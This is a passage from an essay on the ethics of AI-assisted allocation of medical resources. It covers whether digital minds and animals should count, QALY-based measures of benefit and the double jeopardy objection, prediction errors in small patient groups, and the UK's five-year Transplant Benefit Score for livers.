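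The essay's evidence about people's beliefs is weak. It lists personal and professional links between senior staff and effective altruism, a movement it describes as aligned with utilitarianism. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they think AI would be morally better than us. Links to a movement don't show that someone accepts the most extreme conclusion its ideas could support, and the essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

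Its argument about trade-offs is better. Nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the split that Shulman and Bostrom describe. If voters' decision to keep humans in charge greatly limited the welfare of future AIs, a consistent total utilitarian could think that reversing it was worth risking human survival.

The essay is less fair to Shulman and Bostrom. It correctly quotes them as saying that a world of super-beneficiaries would contain far more welfare, but it presents the human share as a way to avoid an unpopular conclusion. They defend that share partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality, and they warn that a naive way of respecting digital minds "could be disastrous for humanity".

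### Weighting welfare by connection

As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, which rejects the second premise. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should maximise

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i)\, w(i).$$

Here $w(i)$ is the welfare of being $i$, and $c_u(i)$ takes the place of the weight $w_i$ in the allocation formula. It measures how much of the agent's pattern $u$ that being carries, meaning the memories, relationships, values and history that make the agent who it is. If the pieces of the pattern are independent, the weight is

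$$c_u(i) = \sum_{k \in K_i} \frac{h_k}{n_k\, h_{\text{total}}},$$

where $K_i$ is the set of pieces that being $i$ carries, $h_k$ is the amount of information in piece $k$, $n_k$ is the number of beings that carry that piece, and $h_{\text{total}}$ is the amount of information in the whole pattern. A private memory shared by two people therefore connects them far more than a language shared by millions.

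For a public official, $u$ is the pattern of the community. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. The mayor should not, because the monster has no part in the city's shared life.

The weakness of this idea is clear in hospitals. Hendrycks estimates that a typical person gives a weight of $7.5 \times 10^{-12}$ to a stranger from the same culture and $6.3 \times 10^{-13}$ to a foreign stranger. The estimates are illustrative and describe an individual's concern, but if a hospital used the same ratio, a foreign patient would need to gain almost 12 times as much from treatment as a local one to have equal priority. The outsiders in group C needed a weight above 0.5 to get any treatment, so with a weight of about 0.08, none of them would be treated.

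Minority patients could get more or less weight than majority patients, regardless of how ill anyone is, depending on how designers define the community. Suppose a city has 900 people from one culture and 100 from another, and the two cultures contain equal amounts of information. If the community's pattern includes both cultures, each member of the minority carries a hundredth of one and each member of the majority carries a nine-hundredth of the other, so a minority patient gets nine times the weight. If the designers leave out the minority's culture, its members get no weight from culture.

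Hendrycks says that shared characteristics such as race provide "negligible" reasons for concern. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* (2026) objects that they should provide none. This objection is especially strong for a system that ranks patients, because even a negligible weight can decide between two patients with the same prognosis. It also asks whether a wife who has lost her shared memories to dementia would matter barely more to her husband than any other dementia patient. A hospital would face the same problem with any isolated patient. Hendrycks wants governments to help lonely people rebuild their ties, but this can't help someone who needs a bed tonight.

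Under Eigenism, AI systems may still compete with patients for resources. Hendrycks estimates that a close AI companion, if sentient, would have a weight of 0.070, about nine billion times that of a human stranger from the same culture. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that we may have closer social ties to AI assistants than to people on the other side of the world.

Large numbers of AIs cause a further difficulty. Hendrycks calculates what happens when $M$ newcomers, who share only generic information with a community, join its $N$ existing members:

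$$\Delta S \approx g\,(w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}})\,\frac{M}{M+N},$$

where $g$ is the fraction of the community's pattern that is generic, and $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the welfare of each newcomer and each existing member. If the newcomers are barely happy, the change is negative, so the community has no reason to create them. But the sign reverses when they are happier than the members. Suppose generic information makes up 1% of the pattern, the newcomers equal the members in number, and each has 1,000 times a member's welfare. The change is then $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 999 \approx 5$, compared with a total of 1 for the original community. One monster in a large city would still count for almost nothing, but a large enough population of them would not.

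### Moret's case against excluding non-humans

Moret argues that leaving sentient non-humans out of an AI's values is unjust. Moret is criticising coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. Animals and digital minds would then matter only as far as those idealised humans cared about them.

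Moret compares this with a system that consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. After enough reflection, the men might decide to give women's interests equal weight. We would still reject the system, because women would depend on men's goodwill. Stuart Russell has replied that human preferences already include concern for animals' well-being. But factory farming suggests that this concern does little to protect them, and a superintelligence could create digital minds in far larger numbers than any animal population.

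The alternative is to include the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Moret adds the safeguard that future beings count only once they exist. Without it, an AI could satisfy its objective by creating huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes. The safeguard lets existing beings decide which minds to create, but super-beneficiaries would still count in full once they existed.

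Moret doubts that anyone should try this in practice. A small error, such as a reversed sign in the objective, could cause suffering on an enormous scale, and an attempt to include animals might provoke a backlash that leaves them worse off. *AI Alignment*, a paper by Peter Singer, Soenke Ziesche and others, argues more modestly that we should prevent harm to animals when this does not involve significant costs.

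The comparison with men and women is a persuasive argument for including animals in some way. It supports the first premise and part of the second, but it doesn't show that an AI should maximize the total of everyone's welfare.

### Three limits on the competition

The table shows how three possible limits would apply if digital minds produced 120 times as much welfare per unit of resources as humans, and if this ratio stayed constant however much each group received.

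| Rule | Premise it denies | Humans' share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 0% |
| Count humans only | equal welfare counts equally | 100% |
| Discount by a 10% chance of sentience | that non-humans certainly have welfare | 0% |
| Discount by a 0.5% chance of sentience | that non-humans certainly have welfare | 100% |
| Guarantee a human share | the largest total is always best | the guaranteed share |

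Counting only human welfare protects patients most reliably, but it allows harm to sentient non-humans. An AI system that gave animals zero weight would accept any amount of animal suffering in drug tests for a trivial medical gain. The rule also needs a justification. Suleyman's reason, that AI systems feel nothing, would exclude AI systems but not animals. If the reason is that humans can reason, it could also exclude patients with severe cognitive disabilities. Defenders who appeal simply to species membership can point out that states already favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other humans, and ask whether this one would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

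Discounting for uncertainty avoids treating doubtful cases as worthless, but it makes patients' treatment depend on a probability of sentience that nobody can measure. In the example, humans get everything if that probability is below 1 in 120, or about 0.8%, and nothing if it is above. If the efficiency advantage were a million-fold, the threshold would fall to one in a million. The discount also creates an incentive to build AI systems that appear conscious, since seeming more conscious could bring them more resources.

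A guaranteed share protects humans without denying that other beings matter, but those beings lose whatever welfare they could have gained from the reserved resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to society's willingness to support elderly and disabled people whose needs are expensive. The same reasoning suggests guaranteeing an amount of care rather than a percentage of resources, because a percentage that is generous in a vastly richer world would be too small to keep almost any hospital open today.

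The arrangement would also have to last, even though humans might one day be a small minority among more capable minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. They consider whether it is wrong to design a mind to consent to its own smaller claim, and note that programmers must give it some preferences anyway. The systems that allocate treatment now have no such minds to share with. For them, a protected budget for patients combined with the modest rule about animals would avoid the worst consequences of each position.

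## How benefit is measured and predicted

Once a person is in the counted population, their chance of treatment depends heavily on $b_i$, their predicted benefit from it. To calculate $b_i$, designers need ways to value a change in health and to predict it.

### Where health scores come from

QALYs require a score for every state of health, and researchers get these scores by asking people to compare imaginary lives. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state, such as severe pain and trouble walking, and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers "six" gives the state a score of 6/10, or 0.6.

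The standard gamble uses risk instead of time. The person chooses between living in the health state for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the person has no preference. If that happens at 85%, the score is 0.85. The two methods can give different scores, because someone willing to give up a few years at the end of life may still fear an immediate death.

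NICE's questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, covers five aspects of health with five possible answers each, giving 3,125 possible health states, too many to ask people about each one. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) used time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults to value 102 of these states and a statistical model to estimate the rest. The worst state scored −0.567, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which means that on average the public considers it worse than being dead.

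These adults were a sample of the general public, and most people have never lived in the states they are asked to value. *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* describes the usual defence of asking the public, which is that public money pays for the care, so the public should decide what each state is worth. But people who live with a condition know more about it. *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* reports that young wheelchair users define quality of life partly by achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, which standard questionnaires do not explicitly measure. Many people also adapt to a disability over time, especially one they were born with.

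Another weakness of the defence is that the public answered the questions behind the scores but was never asked whether the scores should be used to choose between patients. The interviews ask people about their own health, and OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that this differs from asking how a health service should share its resources. When researchers ask about sharing, many people would put better quality of life ahead of longer life for patients near death.

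Switching to patients' own answers would help some patients and harm others. Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.5 and people who have it score it at 0.8. With the patients' score, keeping one of them alive for a year counts as 0.8 QALYs instead of 0.5, but curing one of them for a year counts as 0.2 instead of 0.5.

### How the measure redirects treatment

A system that counts QALYs spends the whole budget on group A, but one that counts life-years gained spends it all on group B, because treatment gives each of the ten people in B 20 more years, while the members of A will live just as long without it. Life-years are easier to measure than QALYs and don't require a judgment about what a disabled life is worth. But a system that counted only life-years would never pay for a hip replacement or for pain relief that didn't lengthen life.

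England is now making a smaller change of measure. On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would replace its old health scores, which came from interviews in the 1990s, with those from Rowen and colleagues (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 earlier NICE decisions with the new scores and left the other assumptions unchanged. All 17 cancer treatments gained QALYs, by 12.5% on average. The 11 non-cancer treatments that improved patients' lives without lengthening them all lost QALYs, by 37.5% on average, and their cost per QALY rose by 61%.

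This happens because the new scores are mostly higher and closer together. Suppose a skin treatment raises a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 on the old scores, and from 0.65 to 0.78 on the new ones. Its yearly benefit falls from 0.2 to 0.13. A cancer drug that gives someone an extra year at the lower level of health now adds 0.65 QALYs instead of 0.5.

NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) lists people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis among those who may lose from the new value set. The update changes the measured benefit of drugs without changing how well they work. NICE expects little effect on access, partly because a small price cut could often make up the difference, but it cautions that 11 results are too few to generalise from. Lamb, who writes for the drug industry's trade association, warns that patients could lose access to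 some medicines.

### The double jeopardy objection

Disabled people's main complaint about QALYs concerns life-saving treatment. Two patients, Michele and Nina, need the same donated heart, and each would live 40 years with it. Michele is paraplegic and in constant pain, with a health score of 0.5, and Nina has a limp, with a score of 0.95. Saving Michele yields 20 QALYs and saving Nina yields 38, so a system that maximises QALYs gives Nina the heart.

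Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, called this double jeopardy. Misfortune has already left a person with a poor quality of life, and using QALYs then gives her lower priority for treatment because of it. Harris argued that the value of a life is mainly its value to the person living it. On this view, if Michele wants to go on living as much as Nina does, her claim to the heart is just as strong. This kind of objection helped to defeat a plan in Oregon to rank treatments by QALYs.

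Singer, McKie and colleagues defended QALYs with a series of cases in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995), and Green and Vargas work through the numbers in *QALYs and fairness*. In one case, treatment can improve quality of life but not length. It would raise Karen, who is disabled, from 0.5 to 0.75 for 40 years, a gain of 10 QALYs. It would raise Lisa, who has a limp, from 0.95 to 1 over the same period, a gain of 2. Maximising QALYs means treating Karen, so the method has no general bias against disabled people. *The "Double Jeopardy" Objection to QALYs* (2014) makes the same point more broadly, arguing that the calculation counts only what treatment would add, not how badly off the patient was before. On this view, a patient whom treatment can help only a little has terrible luck, but it isn't unfair to treat someone who would benefit more.

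In the last case, the patients differ in life expectancy rather than disability. Otto and Richard both need a heart and have about the same quality of life. With a transplant, Otto would live 20 years before another illness killed him, while Richard would live 38. Most people would accept giving the heart to Richard, at least if the gap were wide enough. Singer and colleagues ask: if it is fair to prefer Richard because he gains more, why is it unfair to prefer Nina?

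One answer is that Michele's quality-of-life weight of 0.5 is an opinion, mostly held by people who have never been paraplegic, while Otto's 20 years are a fact about him. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, notes that people who are blind, deaf or paralysed report being as happy as others once they have adapted, and sees this as a strong argument for considering them equally. If Michele's life is better than the public imagines, QALYs understate what she would gain from the heart, and a utilitarian should also object to the 0.5. This argument is weaker for her constant pain, because there is less reason to think that she has adapted to it.

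Negative scores make the problem worse. Saving someone who will spend ten years in the worst state on the UK scale counts as −5.67 QALYs, so a system that maximises the total would refuse the treatment even if it were free. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that patients in states the public considers worse than death usually think their lives are well worth living. The utilitarian reply relies on treatment doing patients little good, so it cannot justify refusing these patients.

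If the scores were accurate, the disagreement would be only about fairness. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, Singer and colleagues argue that people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose rules without knowing who they will be, would choose to maximise QALYs. Someone with an equal chance of being Michele or Nina would do better, on average, if Nina got the heart. But Michele never has that equal chance in real life. Whenever two patients differ only in disability, maximising QALYs means treating the one without it.

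One difficulty with Harris's position is that it seems to allow no exceptions for quality of life. Savulescu points out that nobody would give a permanently unconscious patient an equal claim to a heart, so quality must matter at some point. Many cases are less clear, and doctors may draw the line in the wrong place. Savulescu cites a study of major US centres that found only 26 patients with Down syndrome listed for a heart transplant between 1992 and 2020. Their outcomes were comparable to those of other children, although doctors had already chosen them as suitable.

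### Counting all added years equally

Some researchers propose keeping the QALY for improvements in health but counting every added year of life the same for everyone. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* compares the two methods using a treatment that raises the chance of surviving an illness from 10% to 100%. Survivors without a prior disability have a health score of 0.8, and those with one have a score of 0.4. Over one period, the treatment is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 QALYs to the first group and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the second. On the equal-value measure, it is worth 0.9 to both groups.

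Michele and Nina would then have equal claims to the heart. Groups A and B would also tie, because A would still gain 200 QALYs and B's 200 added years would count in full. The designers would need another reason to choose between them.

Unlike QALYs, the equal-value measure does not distinguish good years from bad. If two cancer drugs each add five years, it ranks them the same even if one causes constant nausea. Harris had already argued that QALYs are a good way to choose between treatments for one patient but a bad way to choose between patients, which seems to solve this problem. A hospital could use added years to decide who gets treated, and then let that person pick the treatment.

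In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord show how measuring benefit can go wrong. Alice and Beth, both 20, will soon die of the same disease, and the clinic can treat only one of them. Beth could have either of two treatments, one giving her a longer life without sight and the other a shorter life with it. After careful thought, she strongly prefers the shorter life.

| Option | Result | Added years | QALYs, with blindness at 0.5 |
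|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice lives 45 years, blind | 45 | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth lives 60 years, blind | 60 | 30 |
| Z | Beth lives 35 years in full health | 35 | 35 |

Maximising added years means choosing Y, which overrides Beth's wishes and helps nobody else. Under the two-step rule, Beth gets priority because she could live 60 years with Y, and she then picks Z. But suppose the vial of Y, which nobody was going to use, breaks just before the doctor injects her with Z. Beth's best remaining option is 35 years, so the rule now requires the doctor to treat Alice instead.

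Beckstead and Ord prove that any way of ranking these options has at least one of four faults. It ranks a smaller benefit above a larger one (X over Y), overrides a patient for no gain (Y over Z), ranks a healthy life above a longer life with a disability (Z over X), or ranks the options in a circle. Lotteries don't avoid the problem. Beckstead and Ord conclude that QALYs, which have the third fault, are much more plausible than critics suggest.

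The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish which fault is worst. A rule that occasionally gives strange answers when a vial breaks may be more acceptable than one that puts disabled patients second whenever lives are at stake. An AI system that maximises one fixed total cannot follow the two-step rule, because its ranking of X and Z never depends on whether Y is in stock. The designers would have to write the rule in separately.

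Harris rejects counting years of life as well as QALYs. In one of his examples, six patients would each gain one year from treatment, and George would gain seven years at five times the cost. Money spent on George buys 1.4 years for every year it would buy the others, so a system that counts years treats George and leaves five people to die whom the same money could have saved. Harris would save as many lives as possible, however long they last. He accepts that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but would let the patient decide. His rule protects people with short life expectancies, but it treats a gain of two years and a gain of 38 years as equal claims.

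### When prediction splits a group

All these measures depend on a forecast of what treatment will do. Until recently, the best forecast was often an average for everyone with the same diagnosis. AI can replace that average with a separate estimate for each patient.

Suppose a scheme pays for any treatment that yields at least 1 QALY per unit of money. A hundred patients share a diagnosis, cost 1 unit each to treat and gain 2 QALYs on average, so they all qualify. Then an AI model correctly predicts that 20 of them will gain 8 QALYs each and the other 80 will gain 0.5 each. Treatment would help each patient as much as before, but the 80 now fall below the limit and the scheme refuses them. This saves the scheme 80 units, but the refused patients lose a total of 40 QALYs.

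Whether this is an improvement depends on where the money goes. If the scheme spends it on treatments that just meet its limit, the 80 units buy 80 QALYs for other people, twice what the 80 patients lost. If an insurer keeps the money, the 80 patients still lose 40 QALYs and no other patient gains any. The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot earn a percentage of what they save, so at least part of those savings does not go to patients.

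Prediction can also make more patients eligible for treatment. Suppose another treatment averages only 0.9 QALYs per unit, so the scheme refuses it to everyone. If an AI model finds that one patient in ten would gain 4.5 QALYs, those patients can now receive it.

### Costly cancer treatment

In *AI, Wicked Problems, and Health Care Distributive Justice* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Fleck describes CAR T-cell therapy, in which a laboratory re-engineers a blood cancer patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. The therapy costs $475,000, and 40% of patients have a reaction that adds another $200,000. About 30% of patients die within a year despite treatment, while the rest gain one to four years. Fleck expects AI will soon be able to identify that 30% in advance with 90% confidence.

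Refusing dying patients a drug that might give them a little more time could pay for other people's care. Fleck counts 77 million Americans with no health insurance or very inadequate insurance, some of whom could gain a decade or two of life from treatment they can't afford. But doctors would have to tell the dying patients that the drug exists and that they can't have it. Fleck calls this a wicked problem, meaning that every solution is ethically at least as bad as the situation it replaces, and asks readers whether they would accept the policy for their future selves.

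If 300 of 1,000 patients would die within a year of treatment, and the AI classifies 90% of each group correctly, it flags 270 of the 300, along with 70 of the 700 who would have lived longer. The hospital refuses to treat all 340, about one in five of them by mistake. Treatment costs $555,000 on average, so the refusals save about $189 million. The 270 lose less than a year each and the 70 lose up to four years each, for a total of at most 550 years. The refusals therefore save more than $340,000 for every year of life lost, and a health system could almost certainly save more years of life by spending that money elsewhere.

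This makes a strong case for the policy in a system with one shared budget, which the US doesn't have. A private insurer that refuses to cover CAR T-cell therapy has no duty to spend the savings on people it doesn't insure, so the 77 million might get nothing unless a law required it to.

### Was ignorance protecting people?

Before the prediction, the scheme spent 80 units on patients who gained 40 QALYs, while it refused other people treatments that would have done up to almost twice as much good for the money. Those people were worse off because the scheme couldn't tell which patients would respond well, though nobody could see this. The protection was also arbitrary, because the 80 patients got treatment only by sharing a diagnosis with 20 people who responded well. Another 80 patients with equally poor prospects but a different diagnosis would have been refused all along.

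People who don't yet know how much treatment would help them should usually want the prediction. The best argument for ignorance is that it acts as a kind of insurance, because people share the risk of being someone whom treatment barely helps. But if all 100 people are treated, each can expect 2 QALYs. If the 80 whom treatment would barely help are refused it, each of the 100 can expect 1.6 QALYs beforehand, plus a share of whatever the savings buy. If the savings buy 80 QALYs for the same group, each person's expected total rises to 2.4.

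This reasoning fails when the savings go to other people, or when the prediction depends on something people have from birth, such as a gene. Someone who carries the gene was never in the same position as everyone else, and loses each time the scheme uses it to make a prediction, much as Michele does.

Ignorance therefore hid real waste, but it also protected some people who had a good claim to protection. If half a year of life is worth paying for, the scheme can openly lower its limit for dying patients. That would cover everyone with the same prospects, whatever their disease.

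### Predicting how patients will behave

Predicting how much a patient will benefit from treatment can involve predicting how they will behave. Drinking again is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant, and patients who don't take their anti-rejection drugs are more likely to lose the organ. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) imagine two patients who are each twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because their immune system is primed to attack it and the other because they are predicted not to take the drugs. They argue that a system should treat both patients the same, because a wasted liver is an equal loss in either case.

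The argument rests only on benefit, not on whether the second patient deserves less. Punishing people for things they haven't done seems unfair, especially if they die before they get the chance to behave well. The main question is therefore whether the predictions are good enough. One AI model that predicts harmful drinking after a transplant scored 0.692, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a patient who will drink harmfully than to one who won't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. MELD, which many countries use to rank patients by urgency, scores about 0.7. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts MELD can't reject behavioural predictions for being inaccurate.

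The comparison shows that the two tools are similarly accurate, but it does not show that either is accurate enough. Of the patients the drinking model predicted would drink harmfully, 18% did not. The paper argues that imperfect tools can still help a population, citing a malaria vaccine that is 39% effective and reduces child deaths by 13%. But a patient whom the model wrongly marks may miss out on a liver transplant, while a child for whom the vaccine fails is usually no worse off than without it.

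A prediction about a patient's behaviour depends partly on what the hospital does next. Someone may miss doses because the clinic is two hours away or the drugs cost too much, and better follow-up could change that. If the system treats the risk as a fixed fact about the patient, it counts poor support as a reason to refuse treatment. This is a good reason to offer help before lowering anyone's priority. Doctors can also manage some immune risks, so behavioural risks are not the only ones that can change.

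The researchers surveyed 172 UK adults. Most thought that predicted medication use (78.6%) and lower future drinking (76.5%) should raise a patient's priority, while few thought the same of lower future criminality (24.7%) or contribution to society (21.2%). In a separate test, 91.9% accepted giving a patient lower priority because of an immune risk, and 69.8% accepted it because of predicted failure to take medication. The researchers described an AI that is right 90% of the time, so the test measured support for a much more accurate tool than the one for drinking. They also said that the AI based its prediction on a genetic test, which makes the behaviour sound less like a choice.

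### Errors and small groups

Errors can make a useful prediction harmful. If the AI misclassifies the same proportion of both types among the 100 patients, some who would have gained 8 QALYs go untreated, while some who gain 0.5 receive treatment.

| Error rate | Patients refused | Units saved | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 10% | 74 | 74 | 52 |
| 20% | 68 | 68 | 64 |
| 30% | 62 | 62 | 76 |

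If the saved money buys 1 QALY per unit elsewhere, refusing patients does more good than harm up to an error rate of about 22%. Above that rate, treating everyone would do more good than following the AI.

An acceptable average error rate can hide a group for which the AI's predictions are worse than useless. If the AI errs on 30% of patients in a minority that makes up 5% of the total, and on 9% of all other patients, its overall error rate is still only about 10%. Testing the minority separately may not settle the question. If the hospital has records for 20 patients from the minority and the AI gets two of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate in that group runs from about 1% to 32%, so its predictions could be excellent for the group or worse than useless.

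Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues suggest leaving out predictors that closely track ethnicity, and monitoring results for each protected group. Leaving out predictors can make the predictions less accurate for everyone, and monitoring takes years when a group is small. Another option is to refuse a patient only when the evidence clearly puts the benefit below the limit, and otherwise to use the average for the diagnosis. Small groups would then get some treatment that larger groups are denied, and the scheme would waste some money. That seems better than denying people treatment because a hospital has too few records of patients like them.

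Mistaken refusals are also harder to detect than mistaken treatments. A hospital's records show when a treated patient died within months, but not when a patient who was refused would have lived for years with treatment. That patient dies, so the prediction looks correct. The only direct way to find out how often this happens is to keep treating a random sample of the patients the AI would refuse and count how many do well.

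## Objectives that stand in for patients' benefit

A system can make accurate predictions and still deprive people of treatment if it predicts the wrong thing. Nobody can observe both how long a patient lived with treatment and how long the same patient would have lived without it, so designers have no direct record of benefit to learn from. They do have records of deaths in the first few years, bills and days in a nursing home. A system that predicts or optimises one of these uses a proxy for benefit. Patients whose benefit the proxy leaves out can then go untreated even though they belong to the counted population.

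### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, and the centre chose a patient according to need. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, then introduced a national scheme for livers from donors who die of a brain injury, about half of the total. Centres still choose who gets most of the others, which come from donors whose hearts have stopped.

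The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the designers considered: giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the patient who would live longest with it, or to the patient who would gain the most extra life from it. They chose the third. NHS Blood and Transplant expected this to bring more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

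To measure the gain, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient whenever a liver becomes available. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the inputs, which are 16 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood test results, and six about the donor. Statistical models turn these into two predictions, and the score is the difference between them:

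$$\text{TBS}_i = T_i - W_i.$$

$T_i$ is the number of days patient $i$ can expect to live during the next five years with this liver, and $W_i$ is the number without a transplant. Neither prediction can exceed 1,826 days, the length of five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Attia and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, calculated how the score varies with age. They combined synthetic data with records of patients the Edinburgh transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough for the waiting list.

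| Median | Ages 25–49 | Age 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1573 | 1599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high, although the two groups were equally ill on the usual measures of liver disease, including a median of 56 for both on UKELD, the UK's severity scale. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not favour either age group. The study modelled scores and did not follow who received livers, but it shows clearly that the formula favours older patients.

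### Why later decades don't count

The five-year limit explains the age gap, even though a 30-year-old can gain far more life from a new liver than a 65-year-old. Suppose a younger patient would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while an older patient would live 1 year without and 12 years with one. The table shows how much each gains if the score counts only the years up to a given limit.

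| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 9 |
| 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 17 | 11 |
| No limit | 27 | 11 |

When the score counts at most five years of life after the transplant, both patients get the maximum for that part, so the liver goes to the one who would die sooner without it. The younger patient would rank first only if the score counted more than 14 years.

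Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the designers chose a five-year limit because they had five years of follow-up data. A patient group had warned the designers in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate how much younger people gain. Narayanan and colleagues add that public explanations of the score focused on its inputs, although the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

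The limit also makes $T_i$ nearly the same for most patients, because about 85% survive five years after a transplant. In the Edinburgh data, the medians for the two age groups differ by only 26 days. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on $W_i$, so the score mainly measures need, although it was meant to measure benefit.

$W_i$ is also hard to estimate. Few patients stay on the list for more than two years, because most have died, left or received a liver by then. The sickest tend to get transplants first, so the records of those who remain can make waiting look safer than it is. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) explains that the original models used statistical weights to correct for this. When its statisticians updated the score, they found that the predictions varied greatly with the baseline year, so they replaced the baseline with a simulated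 one. For patients without cancer, they took published short-term death rates for an average patient, a 51-year-old man, and applied them day after day for five years, assuming his disease stayed equally severe.

A separate fault affected people with liver cancer. The scheme used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues report that, as a result, the score predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. During the scheme's first three years, people with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant changed the models in October 2022.

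### The case for the score

The designers tested their choice. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated allocation by need, by survival after transplant and by the difference between the two, using patient records that were not used to build the models. They judged the difference best on deaths on the waiting list and total years lived. In the first two years of the real scheme, deaths on the list fell, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

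These are real achievements, although the score may not have caused all of them. The UK moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, which could have helped very ill patients in areas with few donors. The early improvement has also been uneven. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The proportion has since ranged from 6% to 12%, over a period that includes the pandemic, when several centres temporarily closed.

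A more basic limitation is that the life-years in the simulations come from survival models that cover only five years, the same period the score uses. The simulations therefore can't measure what younger patients lose under the scheme later in life.

Officials also considered fairness when they chose the 2022 update to the score. In a second paper titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), NHS Blood and Transplant tested 14 versions in simulations of 1,194 patients who had joined the list in 2018–19. The version with the most life-years, 4,131, put people with cancer first for only 3% of livers, though they made up 21% of patients. The working group rejected it for that reason. It recommended a version with 3,886 life-years, about 6% fewer, partly because that version treated people with cancer more fairly, putting them first for 15% of livers.

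It did not make a similar correction for age. The table compares the actual allocation with the recommended version.

| Age on joining the list | Received a liver in 2018–19 | Would receive one under the recommended version |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |

The paper acknowledged the shift and attributed it to the older age of patients with cancer. These figures don't support the strongest complaint about the score, made by a liver specialist to the *Financial Times*, that nobody under 45 could ever score high enough. But the number of patients aged 17–29 who got a liver would fall by about a quarter, from 49 to 37. The simulated number of deaths would not reflect this, because only one of the 96 patients in that age group died or became too ill for a transplant, both in reality and in the simulation.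 The main harm of a low score to younger patients is that they stay ill for longer.

### Patients' objections and the official review

Waiting for a transplant can do great harm. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from seven patient organisations, includes an account from someone who waited more than three years and spent much of that time unable to work or do anything except sleep on a sofa. Another patient, who was 27 at the time of the transplant, had planned suicide. A score that counts only days alive does not include the years of illness that an earlier transplant would have spared them.

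The organisations asked for the score to include quality of life and for the review to consider years gained beyond the five-year limit. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and the NHS to explain it. Narayanan and colleagues describe Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who learned of the score by accident. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She found out how the score affected younger people from a web app that a surgeon's research team had built.

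The scheme already makes one exception for patients whose main problem is not the risk of death. People with certain conditions, such as unbearable itching, have their own list, ordered by waiting time. When a liver reaches the main group of adult patients, the computer randomly selects this list 10% of the time. Doctors can also use livers from donors whose hearts have stopped to help younger patients with low scores. PSC Support calls this a lifeline, but these livers are about twice as likely to fail.

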